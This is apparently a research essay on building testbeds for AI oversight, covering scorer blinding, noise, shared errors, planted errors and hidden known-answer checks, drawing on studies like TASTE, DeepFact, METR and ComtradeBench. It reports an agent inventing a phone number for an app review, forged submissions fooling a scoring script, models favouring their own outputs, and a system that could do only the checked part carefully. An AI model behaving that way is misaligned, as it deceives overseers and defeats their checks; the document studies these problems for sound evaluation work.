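The judge's verdict is the most damaging thing a scorer can see. If a statistician scoring a plan knows that the historian judging it approved it, they may look less hard for faults, and each time this sways them, the judge's measured accuracy goes up. Suppose the two would agree on 61% of plans if they worked separately. If the statistician copies the historian's verdict on one plan in five, the two will agree on about 69%, and the extra eight points will look like better oversight. Debate transcripts carry a similar risk because debaters write them to persuade, so scorers should read the plan without the debate.

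Scorers shouldn't know which protocol they are grading either, since many specialists will have a view on whether debate works. This is easy if the protocol only helps historians judge existing plans, because the statistician can grade each plan once and the organisers can use that grade for every protocol. It is harder if a protocol changes the plans, for example by having a model revise them after each objection. The organisers then have to remove traces of the process, such as replies to a critic, and present the plans in random order.

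Testbed designers should also hide from the specialists whether a person or a model wrote each plan, because some specialists mark down anything they take for machine writing and others may trust it too much.

If several specialists grade the same plan, each should record a grade before hearing the others' opinions. Otherwise the most senior or most talkative specialist may sway the others' grades, and agreement among the grades will be little evidence of how reliable any of the specialists is. They can compare notes afterwards, as long as the organisers keep the original grades.

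### Does style give the author away?

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses blinded grading on professional work, such as legal memos and engineering designs. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. They compared models' work with a human professional's, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

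Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames, but they concede that graders may still have recognised which model produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers left these clues in because they didn't want to alter the work.

Testbed designers could check the blinding by asking scorers, after grading, to guess who or what produced each output. Guesses no better than chance would suggest that the blinding worked. Guesses better than chance would be harder to interpret, since a scorer may guess "human" only because the work is good.

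Light editing may sometimes be enough to hide that a model wrote a proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for research projects, after reformatting them and lightly editing the style. The selectors weren't told, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals is a very small sample, though, and selectors looking for machine writing might have found it.

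Baig and colleagues also tried to remove all differences in style. They paraphrased human proposals, adjusted their prompts so that the model's proposals had a similar style, and asked people to choose between them. Each kind won about half the time. But the judges also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the comparison could hardly have detected a real difference in quality. Blinding protects against prejudice, but it doesn't make unreliable graders reliable. The researchers also suspected that the style constraints had limited which ideas could appear.

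In some jobs, style is part of the quality of the work. GDPval's graders took layout into account, and a prompt made up mostly of instructions to check formatting raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. In an experiment on whether historians can spot an invalid trial, scorers should grade the plan's validity separately from its presentation, or they may mistake neat tables for good science.

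### Experts who disagree

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were in comparisons it had lost. In 23% of their ratings, these experts thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

Agreement on research proposals was much lower. For TASTE, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them graded the proposals for each question, working alone at first, then discussing their disagreements in pairs, after which they could change their grades. Because each question had two pairs, Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's preferences with those of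 two people who hadn't been part of that researcher's discussion.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with these two people 53% of the time, barely more than chance. When researchers were strongly confident in a preference after discussion, it matched the other pair's 68% of the time.

Across all levels of confidence, discussion didn't raise agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement improved only when researchers had both talked and felt sure, reaching 68%, compared with 59% for strong confidence without discussion. That group contained only about 60 comparisons, so the standard error of the 68% is at least six points and the rise could easily be chance. However, averaging the two partners' original grades gave no improvement, which is some evidence that the conversation itself contributed.

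The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a single researcher had graded both proposals with strong confidence after discussion and placed them at least two grades apart. The benchmark also limits how often any one proposal appears. Other researchers would agree with an estimated 77% of the labels. This estimate combines different people's grades for the two proposals, because often nobody outside the discussion had graded both. A stricter measure, reported in the authors' summary, uses only people who had graded both and gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

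The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, with a margin of error of about ten points. Comparing this with the 77% isn't quite fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models worked alone. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts those two people's taste.

### What filtering for agreement removes

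According to Fable 5's classification of the recorded discussions, about a third of the researchers' disagreements arose because somebody misread a proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work, which discussion can correct. The task is fuzzy because in 44% of cases the researchers expected different things from a technique or a future AI system, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

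Filtering removes both kinds. In the surviving pairs, a confident researcher saw a large difference in quality, whereas someone deciding which projects to fund mostly has to choose between proposals of similar quality. Filtering for agreement therefore makes the task crisper, even though nobody has written down what makes a proposal good.

This need not ruin a testbed. If specialists agree and outsiders can't see why, the questions suit the kind of test that Bowkis and colleagues proposed. But the results then apply only to clear cases. A team could report a protocol's results separately for the pairs it kept and those it discarded. The labels on the discarded pairs would be poor, but changes in the judges' confidence or in how often they agreed would still be informative.

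The filter also keeps any mistake that the researchers share, which is the kind of error that matters most on a hard-to-supervise task. Suppose most of them overrate proposals with elaborate experiments. Given a pair in which the more elaborate proposal is worse, they will confidently prefer it, people outside their discussion will agree, and the pair will enter the benchmark with the wrong label.

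### How a noisy scorer shrinks a result

Suppose each plan is either acceptable or not. The judge is right with probability *a*, the scorer with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. The judge appears to be right whenever the two agree, which happens if both are right or both are wrong:

apparent accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

With r = 0.77, a perfect judge would score 77%, a judge who is right 80% of the time would score 66%, and one who is right 70% of the time would score 61%. The real difference of 10 points between the last two shrinks to 5.4 points because the formula multiplies every difference by 2r − 1, or 0.54.

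The sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of the size of that difference. For this team, the smaller difference alone would require about 3.4 times as many plans (1/0.54²), and the full factor is a little over four because scores closer to 50% also vary more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 290 verdicts per protocol with a perfect scorer and about 1,240 with this one. If each plan takes an hour to grade, few teams could do that much grading.

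| Scorer's accuracy | Apparent size of a 10-point difference | Sample needed, compared with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 8.2 points | 1.5 times |
| 77% | 5.4 points | 3.4 times |
| 61% | 2.2 points | 21 times |

Grading more plans once each takes fewer grades than having several scorers grade each plan. If one scorer who is right 77% of the time grades each plan, the team needs 3.4 times as many plans and grades as with a perfect scorer. If three such scorers vote independently on each plan, the majority is right about 87% of the time, and the team needs only 1.9 times as many plans but 5.6 times as many grades. Extra scorers are mainly worth having when plans or judges are harder to find than specialists.

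TASTE's 77% is also a rate of agreement, not accuracy. Two equally accurate scorers with independent mistakes agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so agreement of 77% would imply that each is right about 87% of the time. If they share mistakes, each could be right far less often than 77%, since two people with all the same misconceptions would agree every time. Nobody can tell from the agreement rate alone whether the scorers share mistakes.

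### Hiding known answers among the unknown ones

Organisers can estimate a scorer's accuracy by including items whose answers they know. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* with deep research reports, which AI systems write after searching many sources. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed questions in areas where they had published. Each specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and checked individual claims against the scientific literature.

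A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers had introduced an error into a sentence from a report, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew they had to pass them to receive full pay.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 test claims in the main set correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The specialists must have made about 56 mistakes, and since only 23 claims were true, at least 33 of those mistakes were on planted errors. Expertise in the field evidently didn't make the errors easy to catch.

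But the mix of tests was unlike a normal report, so 60.8% isn't a good value of *r* for ordinary claims. Among the other claims in the main set, about 27% were unsupported. If the specialists accepted 90% of true claims, they would have caught about 55% of the planted errors. On that ordinary mix, they would be right about 80% of the time but still miss almost half of the errors. A testbed should therefore measure separately how often its scorers accept good work and how often they catch bad work. The hidden tests also have the usual weakness of planted flaws.

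### Letting a model challenge the scorer

Huang and colleagues tried to improve the labels with a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI agent checks each claim, and where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence. A specialist compares the two cases and decides whether to change the label. The researchers score the agent only after this decision. Over three rounds of audits with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3%, and then 90.9%.

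The specialists didn't simply defer to the agent. On 13.3% of the tests in the first audit, they kept a right answer although the agent was wrong, and a wrong agent persuaded them to abandon one on only 2.8%. On another 22.4%, they corrected their own mistake after seeing the agent's correct answer. No comparison group rechecked the same claims without an agent, so part of the improvement may have come from the second look.

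The specialist and the agent were both wrong on another 11.2% of the tests, and none of these labels improved. The procedure audits only disagreements, so most of these claims were presumably never audited.

Audit-then-score also weakens the blinding, because the specialist sees a model's verdict and arguments. If that model is also being tested, it has influenced the labels used to grade it. Huang and colleagues' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, proposed many of the changes and then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for the best rival. Its influence on the labels probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because no rival beat it on the hidden tests, whose answers its proposals couldn't change. The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the agents' style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5%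 of the labels.

An oversight testbed could keep much of the benefit by having scorers grade blind and submit their grades before seeing objections from a model with no part in the experiment. Scorers could then revise their grades, and the organisers would keep both versions. The organisers should also send back a random sample of undisputed items, since otherwise nobody will re-examine the mistakes that scorer and model share.

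### Rubrics and preferences

A scorer can grade an output against a rubric (a list of criteria worth points) or pick the better of two outputs. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write excellent, good or intermediate answers, and 51 practising lawyers assessed them. A lawyer used a rubric written by other legal experts on some tasks and compared answers in pairs on others.

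When lawyers compared two answers directly, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. With all the lawyers' judgements on each task pooled, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against only 0.150 for the ranking from rubrics.

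The gap between 66.9% and 0.908 comes from averaging. Each comparison between two levels had about 17 judgements per task. If 17 independent people are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. But if the lawyers favour some irrelevant feature, averaging won't remove its effect.

Length may have been such a feature, since the higher-quality answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and asked returning lawyers to compare 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have preferred the better answer about 56% of the time, not much more often than the rubrics did. This comparison may be too harsh on the lawyers, because good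 legal work often is longer and the rubric scores may also have benefited from length.

The intended order is also an imperfect gold label, because it records what the researchers asked the model to produce, and a model told to write an excellent memo doesn't always write a better one. GPT-5.4 picked the "excellent" answer over the "good" one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. The researchers chose instructions that produced subtle differences so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy.

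Comparisons seem better for finding out which of two protocols produces better work, provided the organisers match the outputs for length or at least check its effect. But they don't show whether either output is good enough to use. If a historian has to approve or reject a single trial plan, the testbed needs a scorer who can do the same. A rubric can also show which part of the plan was at fault, and the same rubric can be used for different tasks. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates models on scientific requests, applies the same eight broad dimensions to every task because its designers don't know in advance which tasks they will draw.

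### When scorer and judge make the same mistakes

The noise formula assumes that a scorer is no more likely to be wrong when the judge is wrong. If this fails, the formula needs another term:

apparent accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a) + 2c

Here *c* is the covariance between the judge being right and the scorer being right. It is zero if their mistakes are independent, and positive if they tend to make the same mistakes.

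If a judge is right on 70 of 100 plans and a scorer is right on 77, they agree on about 61 when their mistakes are independent. They agree on 93 if all 23 of the scorer's mistakes fall on plans the judge also got wrong, and on 47 if none do. The judge's accuracy, as measured against the scorer, could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 93%, and knowing *r* doesn't narrow that range.

Shared mistakes can also reverse the ranking of two protocols. Suppose historians are scored by how often they agree with a statistician, who misjudges 23 of every 100 plans under either protocol. With debate, the historians judge 80 plans correctly and their mistakes are unrelated to the statistician's, so the two agree on about 66. Under the other protocol, a model rewrites each plan in a polished style, and the historians judge only 70 correctly. If the polish also misleads the statistician on 18 of the historians'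 30 mistakes, and the statistician's other five mistakes are on plans the historians judged correctly, the two agree on 83. The worse protocol then scores 17 points higher, and a larger sample would only make the team more certain of the wrong ranking.

The risk is most obvious when models both produce the work and grade it. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, built from GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time overall, but less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Part of the drop may have another cause, since the human experts also agreed less with one another about capable models' work.

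In TASTE, on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference only 31% of the time when shown the question and 47% when not. Models tended to reward proposals for answering the question directly, although the instructions told them not to. The sample is small, but if a second model with this tendency had given the final score, it would probably have agreed with many of Fable 5's verdicts and made Fable 5 look like a good judge.

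Human scorers can still make the same mistakes as the judges, since even a historian and a statistician may both favour longer answers. Organisers can reduce these shared mistakes by giving scorers information that the judges lack, such as the raw data behind an analysis, and by choosing scorers trained differently from whoever produced the work. They can also plant errors that they expect everybody to miss, and count how often judge and scorer miss the same ones.

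### Trusting an evaluator with no reference answers

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a way to test a scorer when there are no known answers at all. The idea comes from cryptographic protocols in which one party proves that it knows a secret by responding to unpredictable challenges.

An evaluator claims to know the correct yes-or-no label for an item. In each round, it has to produce a second item that is similar in the relevant ways, along with a label, and can't change either afterwards. A verifier then checks, at random, either whether parts of the new item satisfy the same individual criteria as parts of the original or whether the two items give the same overall result on a rubric. A bluffing evaluator can prepare for one check but, according to the proof, not for both. de Wynter calculates that a bluff goes undetected for *k* rounds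 with probability (1/4)^k, which is about 1.6% after three rounds.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the correct label follows entirely from a rubric and a rule for combining its criteria. This assumption suits some labelling tasks. De Wynter applies the method to a language model that labels text in West Frisian, a language with few labelled examples. If nobody knows the true rubric, users can write a substitute, but the test then shows only whether the evaluator can be trusted relative to that substitute.

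Most of the difficulty in grading fuzzy work is choosing the rubric. Legal experts wrote and reviewed the rubrics in JudgmentBench, but lawyers who used them ranked the better answer higher only 54% of the time. If the rubrics are at fault, rather than how the lawyers applied them, an evaluator could follow them perfectly, pass every round of de Wynter's test, and still barely be able to tell an excellent memo from an intermediate one.

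## What changes when the task is long and open-ended?

A statistician can probably judge a clinical trial plan in about an hour. Suppose an AI system instead spends several days analysing data from a finished trial, and a historian has to decide whether to accept its report. The system will have made hundreds of small choices, such as which patients to exclude and how to handle missing measurements, and the report will mention only some of them.

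### Small choices and opposite answers

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents independently analysed the same stock-exchange data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both measures are valid, and both results can be true, because the dollar total can rise with share prices even as fewer shares change hands. A judge who checked all the arithmetic would find nothing wrong with either report.

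Defining the measure in advance removes only some of the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and collected 4,946 analyses. Another model checked each analysis for faults such as invented results, and passed 3,303. Even among these, some estimates were positive and others negative on the question of whether the policy views of people who watch more television news fit their stated ideology more closely. Human analysts also disagree. When 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

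This freedom also makes results easy to steer. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to look for an analysis that supported it. The second group reported support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. A judge who reads only one sound analysis can't tell whether the agent tried others and discarded them.

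A long task may have no single gold label. The final scorer can decide whether the agent's choices were defensible and whether the report disclosed the ones that mattered. Organisers could also run many analyses and use the spread of results as the reference answer. If defensible analyses find effects in opposite directions, a report that claims a firm effect is overconfident, and a good judge should notice that.

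### Mistakes that show up later

In a long task, early choices limit later ones. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write a program and then extend it through several stages without knowing what comes next. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, more complex kinds of search, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program can pass the first stage's tests but will have to rewrite much of its code at the second stage and again at the fifth. The test results would not reveal this problem to a judge who saw only the first version.

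Orlanski and colleagues keep the tests hidden from the agents. None of the 15 models they tested passed every test at every stage of any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5, the best of them, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, or 28.1% excluding tests carried over from earlier stages. So in nearly half of the stages where its new features worked, the program failed a test from an earlier stage.

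Late errors are harder to spot in the trial report, which has no tests. If the system decides early to drop all patients who left the trial, this could bias every later table, and the tables would still agree with one another.

### A record nobody can read

The system's log would show that decision, but somebody would have to find it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). One hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read at 250 words a minute.

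Judges therefore have to read a sample of the log or rely on a model to search it, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that automated searches may miss things. Logs contain things that the finished work doesn't show. In a test by the same researchers, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with little help, but its log showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review process.

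### Tests that pass unusable work

Experimenters can make a long task measurable by adding a test suite. This restores cheap verification, but the tests may not measure what the experimenters care about. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared automated tests with human judgements of whether code is usable.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its results by hand and found none that a project could use as it was. Eleven of these had also failed the tests, so only four were unusable despite passing. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that they would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, compared with the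 average of 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had needed.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know which changes came from people, and they would have accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the agents' scores on the automated tests.

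Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% is based on only 47 human-written changes, so it could be off by about 13 points either way, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work.

Other features of the study could have moved the result in either direction. The maintainers knew the changes had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since then.

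Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found that this was rare. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and would have accepted a change for only one of them. But these issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which had already been screened to remove many unfair tests. Designers of a new testbed would have to do that screening themselves.

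### What a checklist counts

A checklist can cover written work that no test suite can check. For *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), specialists designed or approved checklists for 11 kinds of task, such as writing clinical notes and summarising legal cases. The legal checklist has 26 items, including the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought.

To grade an output, one language model extracts the output's information on each item, and another model compares it with the information in an expert's own version. Precision is the share of items on which the expert's version supports everything in the output, and recall is the share on which the output includes everything in the expert's version. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

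The outputs addressed more than 67% of the required items, but the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of only 26.8%. A historian checking only for coverage would tick about two thirds of the boxes, even though much of the content was wrong. In summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, outputs that covered more items tended to be less accurate. Current models would probably score higher, but coverage would still be a poor guide for a judge who can't check the content.

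Checklists also narrow the task. Ruan and colleagues selected tasks for which somebody could write a clear checklist, which excludes the fuzziest work. Grading against one expert's version can penalise a different but equally good answer. A fixed list leaves out whatever its writers didn't foresee. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from their agents' analyses into preset categories, about a third didn't fit. In one example, a decision outside those categories changed the conclusion.

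The lists also take experts a long time to write. The one for legal cases took more than ten hours. That is reasonable if the list is used for 100 cases, as in EXPERTLONGBENCH, but not if every task in a testbed needs its own list.

### Experts who have already worked on the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Instead of using tests or a checklist, they had researchers who had worked on the original papers review the result. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Conference reviewers would have been less reliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

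One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect shifts in the data given to a tabular model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. Their goal was to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

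The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they abandoned their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting the shift and concluded that none could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

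The agents had help from AI reviewers, so the study included something close to assisted review. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but listed the serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the tool recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. An oversight testbed has the same problem if every output deserves to fail, since a judge who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Designers need some outputs that deserve to pass, and could get them by including human work or easier questions.

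Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence about how often agents fail. If each attempt had a 77% chance of success, both would still fail about 5% of the time. The reviews are stronger evidence, since neither paper came close to acceptance, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had many of the same faults. But the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design and the interpretation.

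They studied only two papers because each review needed an expert on the exact question and took days.

### A hidden check on part of the work

Open-ended grading needs some protection against work that only looks complete. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the clean records with a log of their work. A scoring script gave points for actions such as reporting the right number of records and logging each retry, but it never compared the submitted records with the true ones.

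The researchers tested the script with forged submissions. It gave 0.987 out of 1 to both a correct set of records and an invented set with a tidy log. When the researchers compared the records with the true ones, the correct set had an F1 of 1 and the invented set had an F1 of 0. The script gave 0.648 to an empty submission with good paperwork, and it deducted 0.398 points from correct records if the accompanying report contradicted them.

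This is an extreme case, because the scorer was a fixed script and the task was clearly defined. Zhang and colleagues also tested the scorers of two other benchmarks, and both scorers rejected the wrong answers the team tried. But a historian reading the trial report is in a similar position to the script. They can see whether the report is complete, consistent and well documented, but not whether the system made up the numbers.

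Zhang and colleagues could score the records exactly, since a program had generated them and the correct set was always known. Designers can include a part with a known answer in an open task too. In the trial example, the organisers could add a simulated dataset with a known treatment effect to the real ones, and compare the system's estimate with the true value after the experiment. An expert would still have to grade the open part, such as whether doctors should prescribe the drug.

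The organisers should keep the AI system, the judge and the experimenters from learning which part of the task has a known answer. A system that knew could do that part carefully and neglect the rest. The organisers should also vary the checked part from task to task and report its score separately, since a correct estimate doesn't make the recommendation sound. In METR's first study, four results passed the tests, but none was usable.

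A hidden check can also save expert time. In METR's second study, maintainers reviewed all 265 of the 475 attempts that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as failures. The maintainers also reviewed 31 of the failures, which showed that the tests had rejected few good changes. A testbed that filters outputs this way should also have experts review some of the rejected outputs, because otherwise nobody will find the good work it throws out.

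### Getting more from 160 hours

Suppose a team runs 20 long tasks and an expert needs eight hours to grade each one. The grading takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the judges' verdicts are right about half the time, the standard error of their measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 22 points, so if the measured accuracy is 50%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Halving the margin would take 80 tasks and 640 hours of grading. All these figures assume that the expert is never wrong.

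The team can get more precision by comparing protocols on the same tasks, grading several stages of each task, or planting errors:

| Design | 95% margin | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| One protocol, 20 tasks | 22 points | 160 hours |
| Two protocols, 20 different tasks each | 31 points on the difference | 320 hours |
| Two protocols, same 20 tasks | 20 points on the difference | 160 hours |
| One protocol, five graded stages per task | 17 points | A little over 160 hours |
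| One protocol, five planted errors per task | 17 points | 50 hours |

Using the same tasks for both protocols helps because some tasks are hard under any protocol, and their difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The 20-point margin assumes that only one protocol leads to the right verdict on a fifth of the tasks. If the protocols' errors are unrelated, the margin stays at 31 points, but the expert still grades half as many outputs. Each protocol needs its own judges, since someone who has already judged a task remembers it. The expert saves no time if the protocols change the outputs, because there are then two versions of each output to grade.

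Pairing runs makes a measurement more precise but doesn't make it valid. Zhang and colleagues ran agents under two patterns of simulated faults, using 20 matched runs. For GPT-5, the benchmark's script showed a statistically significant difference of about 0.01 between the patterns. When they rescored the same runs against the true records, the difference disappeared.

Grading by stage gives the team 100 verdicts instead of 20. If the stages were independent, the margin would fall to 10 points, but a mistake in one stage often causes others. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between stages of the same task. Stage scores can also help locate mistakes, such as the persona agent's decision to stop exploring after five hours. The expert should read the whole project before grading any stage, because some early mistakes become visible only later. The team should still report whether the whole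 project succeeded. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 passed every test in at least one stage of half the problems, but did not complete any problem.

With planted errors, the expert doesn't have to grade the whole report, because the organisers know what they changed. The expert only has to confirm that each change is a real error. If this takes half an hour per error, 100 errors take 50 hours. The margin in the table is for the share of errors that judges catch, again with a correlation of 0.5 between errors in the same report. Judges should also see some reports without planted errors.

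To plant a realistic error in a long report, the organisers should change a decision at the point where the system made it, such as the rule for excluding patients, and have the system redo everything that follows. The error then runs through the whole report, as a natural one would. If they change the rule in the text but leave the tables alone, a judge can catch the error by noticing the mismatch, without knowing any statistics.

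Even then, planted errors test only whether judges catch mistakes the organisers thought of. A team could use them to choose between protocols during development and save the 160 hours of expert grading for reports whose errors nobody planted.

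## Can the answer stay sealed until the experiment is over?

Organisers can avoid both planted errors and days of expert grading if the answer to a question will become known anyway. Biologists have relied on this every two years since 1994 in CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

In CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, laboratories give the organisers the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures they have measured but not published, or expect to measure soon. The organisers post the sequences, and teams have up to about three weeks to submit predicted structures. Assessors who know the teams only by number then compare the predictions with the measured structures. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100. The result was convincing partly because no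 team could have tuned its predictions to structures that hardly anyone had seen.

A measured protein structure is a good gold label, but it is not always independent of the prediction being graded. One laboratory failed for about ten years to work out a protein's structure from its X-ray data, then succeeded in 2020 with the help of AlphaFold 2's prediction. The prediction was graded against a structure it had helped to produce, although that structure still had to fit the X-ray data.

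CASP tests predictors. An oversight experiment would add a judge, who would have to decide which predictions to rely on before the structures came out.

### Research finished after the training cutoff

Most fields have no such contest, but research projects finish in all of them. Bowkis and colleagues propose building testbeds from projects that ended after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. These projects contain fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and their results can't have been in the model's training data.

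In one proposed experiment, an agent receives the meeting notes, draft documents and code of a finished project and has to continue the work. The researchers compare its progress with that of the people who did the project. In another, non-experts try to solve a problem that has already been solved, with agents' help, and the researchers vary how the team is organised and how it reviews its work. They score each arrangement by how well it reproduces the correct results. This is close to sandwiching, with the published conclusion in place of the experts.

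Bowkis and colleagues also suggest scoring summaries by prediction. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a second agent would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then check the new papers instead of all the originals. But if the original conclusions are wrong, a summary that lets the second agent predict them perfectly will still get a perfect score.

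A project log can reveal more than the organisers intend. Suppose a team tried twelve methods and the log stops just after the twelfth, which worked. An agent that continues from there starts with the most important decision, which method to use, already made. Organisers could cut the same log at several points, including some well before the breakthrough, and see whether the agent still finds a method that works.

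The training cutoff keeps the answer out of the model's memory, but the finished paper is public, so a judge or an agent with web access can find it. Blocking web access solves this but takes away a tool that overseers would have in practice.

### Forecasting results as they appear

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) collected 79 experimental results from 52 newly posted papers. To keep the answers sealed, it had models forecast each score from a description of the experiment before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5, with web search, was off by an average of 14.1 points, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with the real scores.

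That correlation could come largely from predicting which tasks are hard. It is weak evidence that the model can predict which of two methods will do better on the same task, where the difference may be only two points. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models on such comparisons, using leaderboard records as the outcomes, and reports that its small models matched or beat frontier models. But the leaderboard results were already public, so the test depends on what each model had been exposed to.

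The description of an experiment can hint at its result even when the result is withheld. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) has a model forecast an experiment's result without tools or web search, and refers to past experiments by aliases. The instructions forbid the model to infer anything from the aliases, their order, missing entries or the possibility that the experiment has already run. Removing such clues from a testbed, for instance by shuffling the order, would be better than trusting a model to ignore them.

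These studies test forecasters. To test oversight, a team could show a non-expert the model's forecast and the reasons for it, and have them decide, before the result comes out, whether to act on the forecast.

### Sealed proofs and human referees

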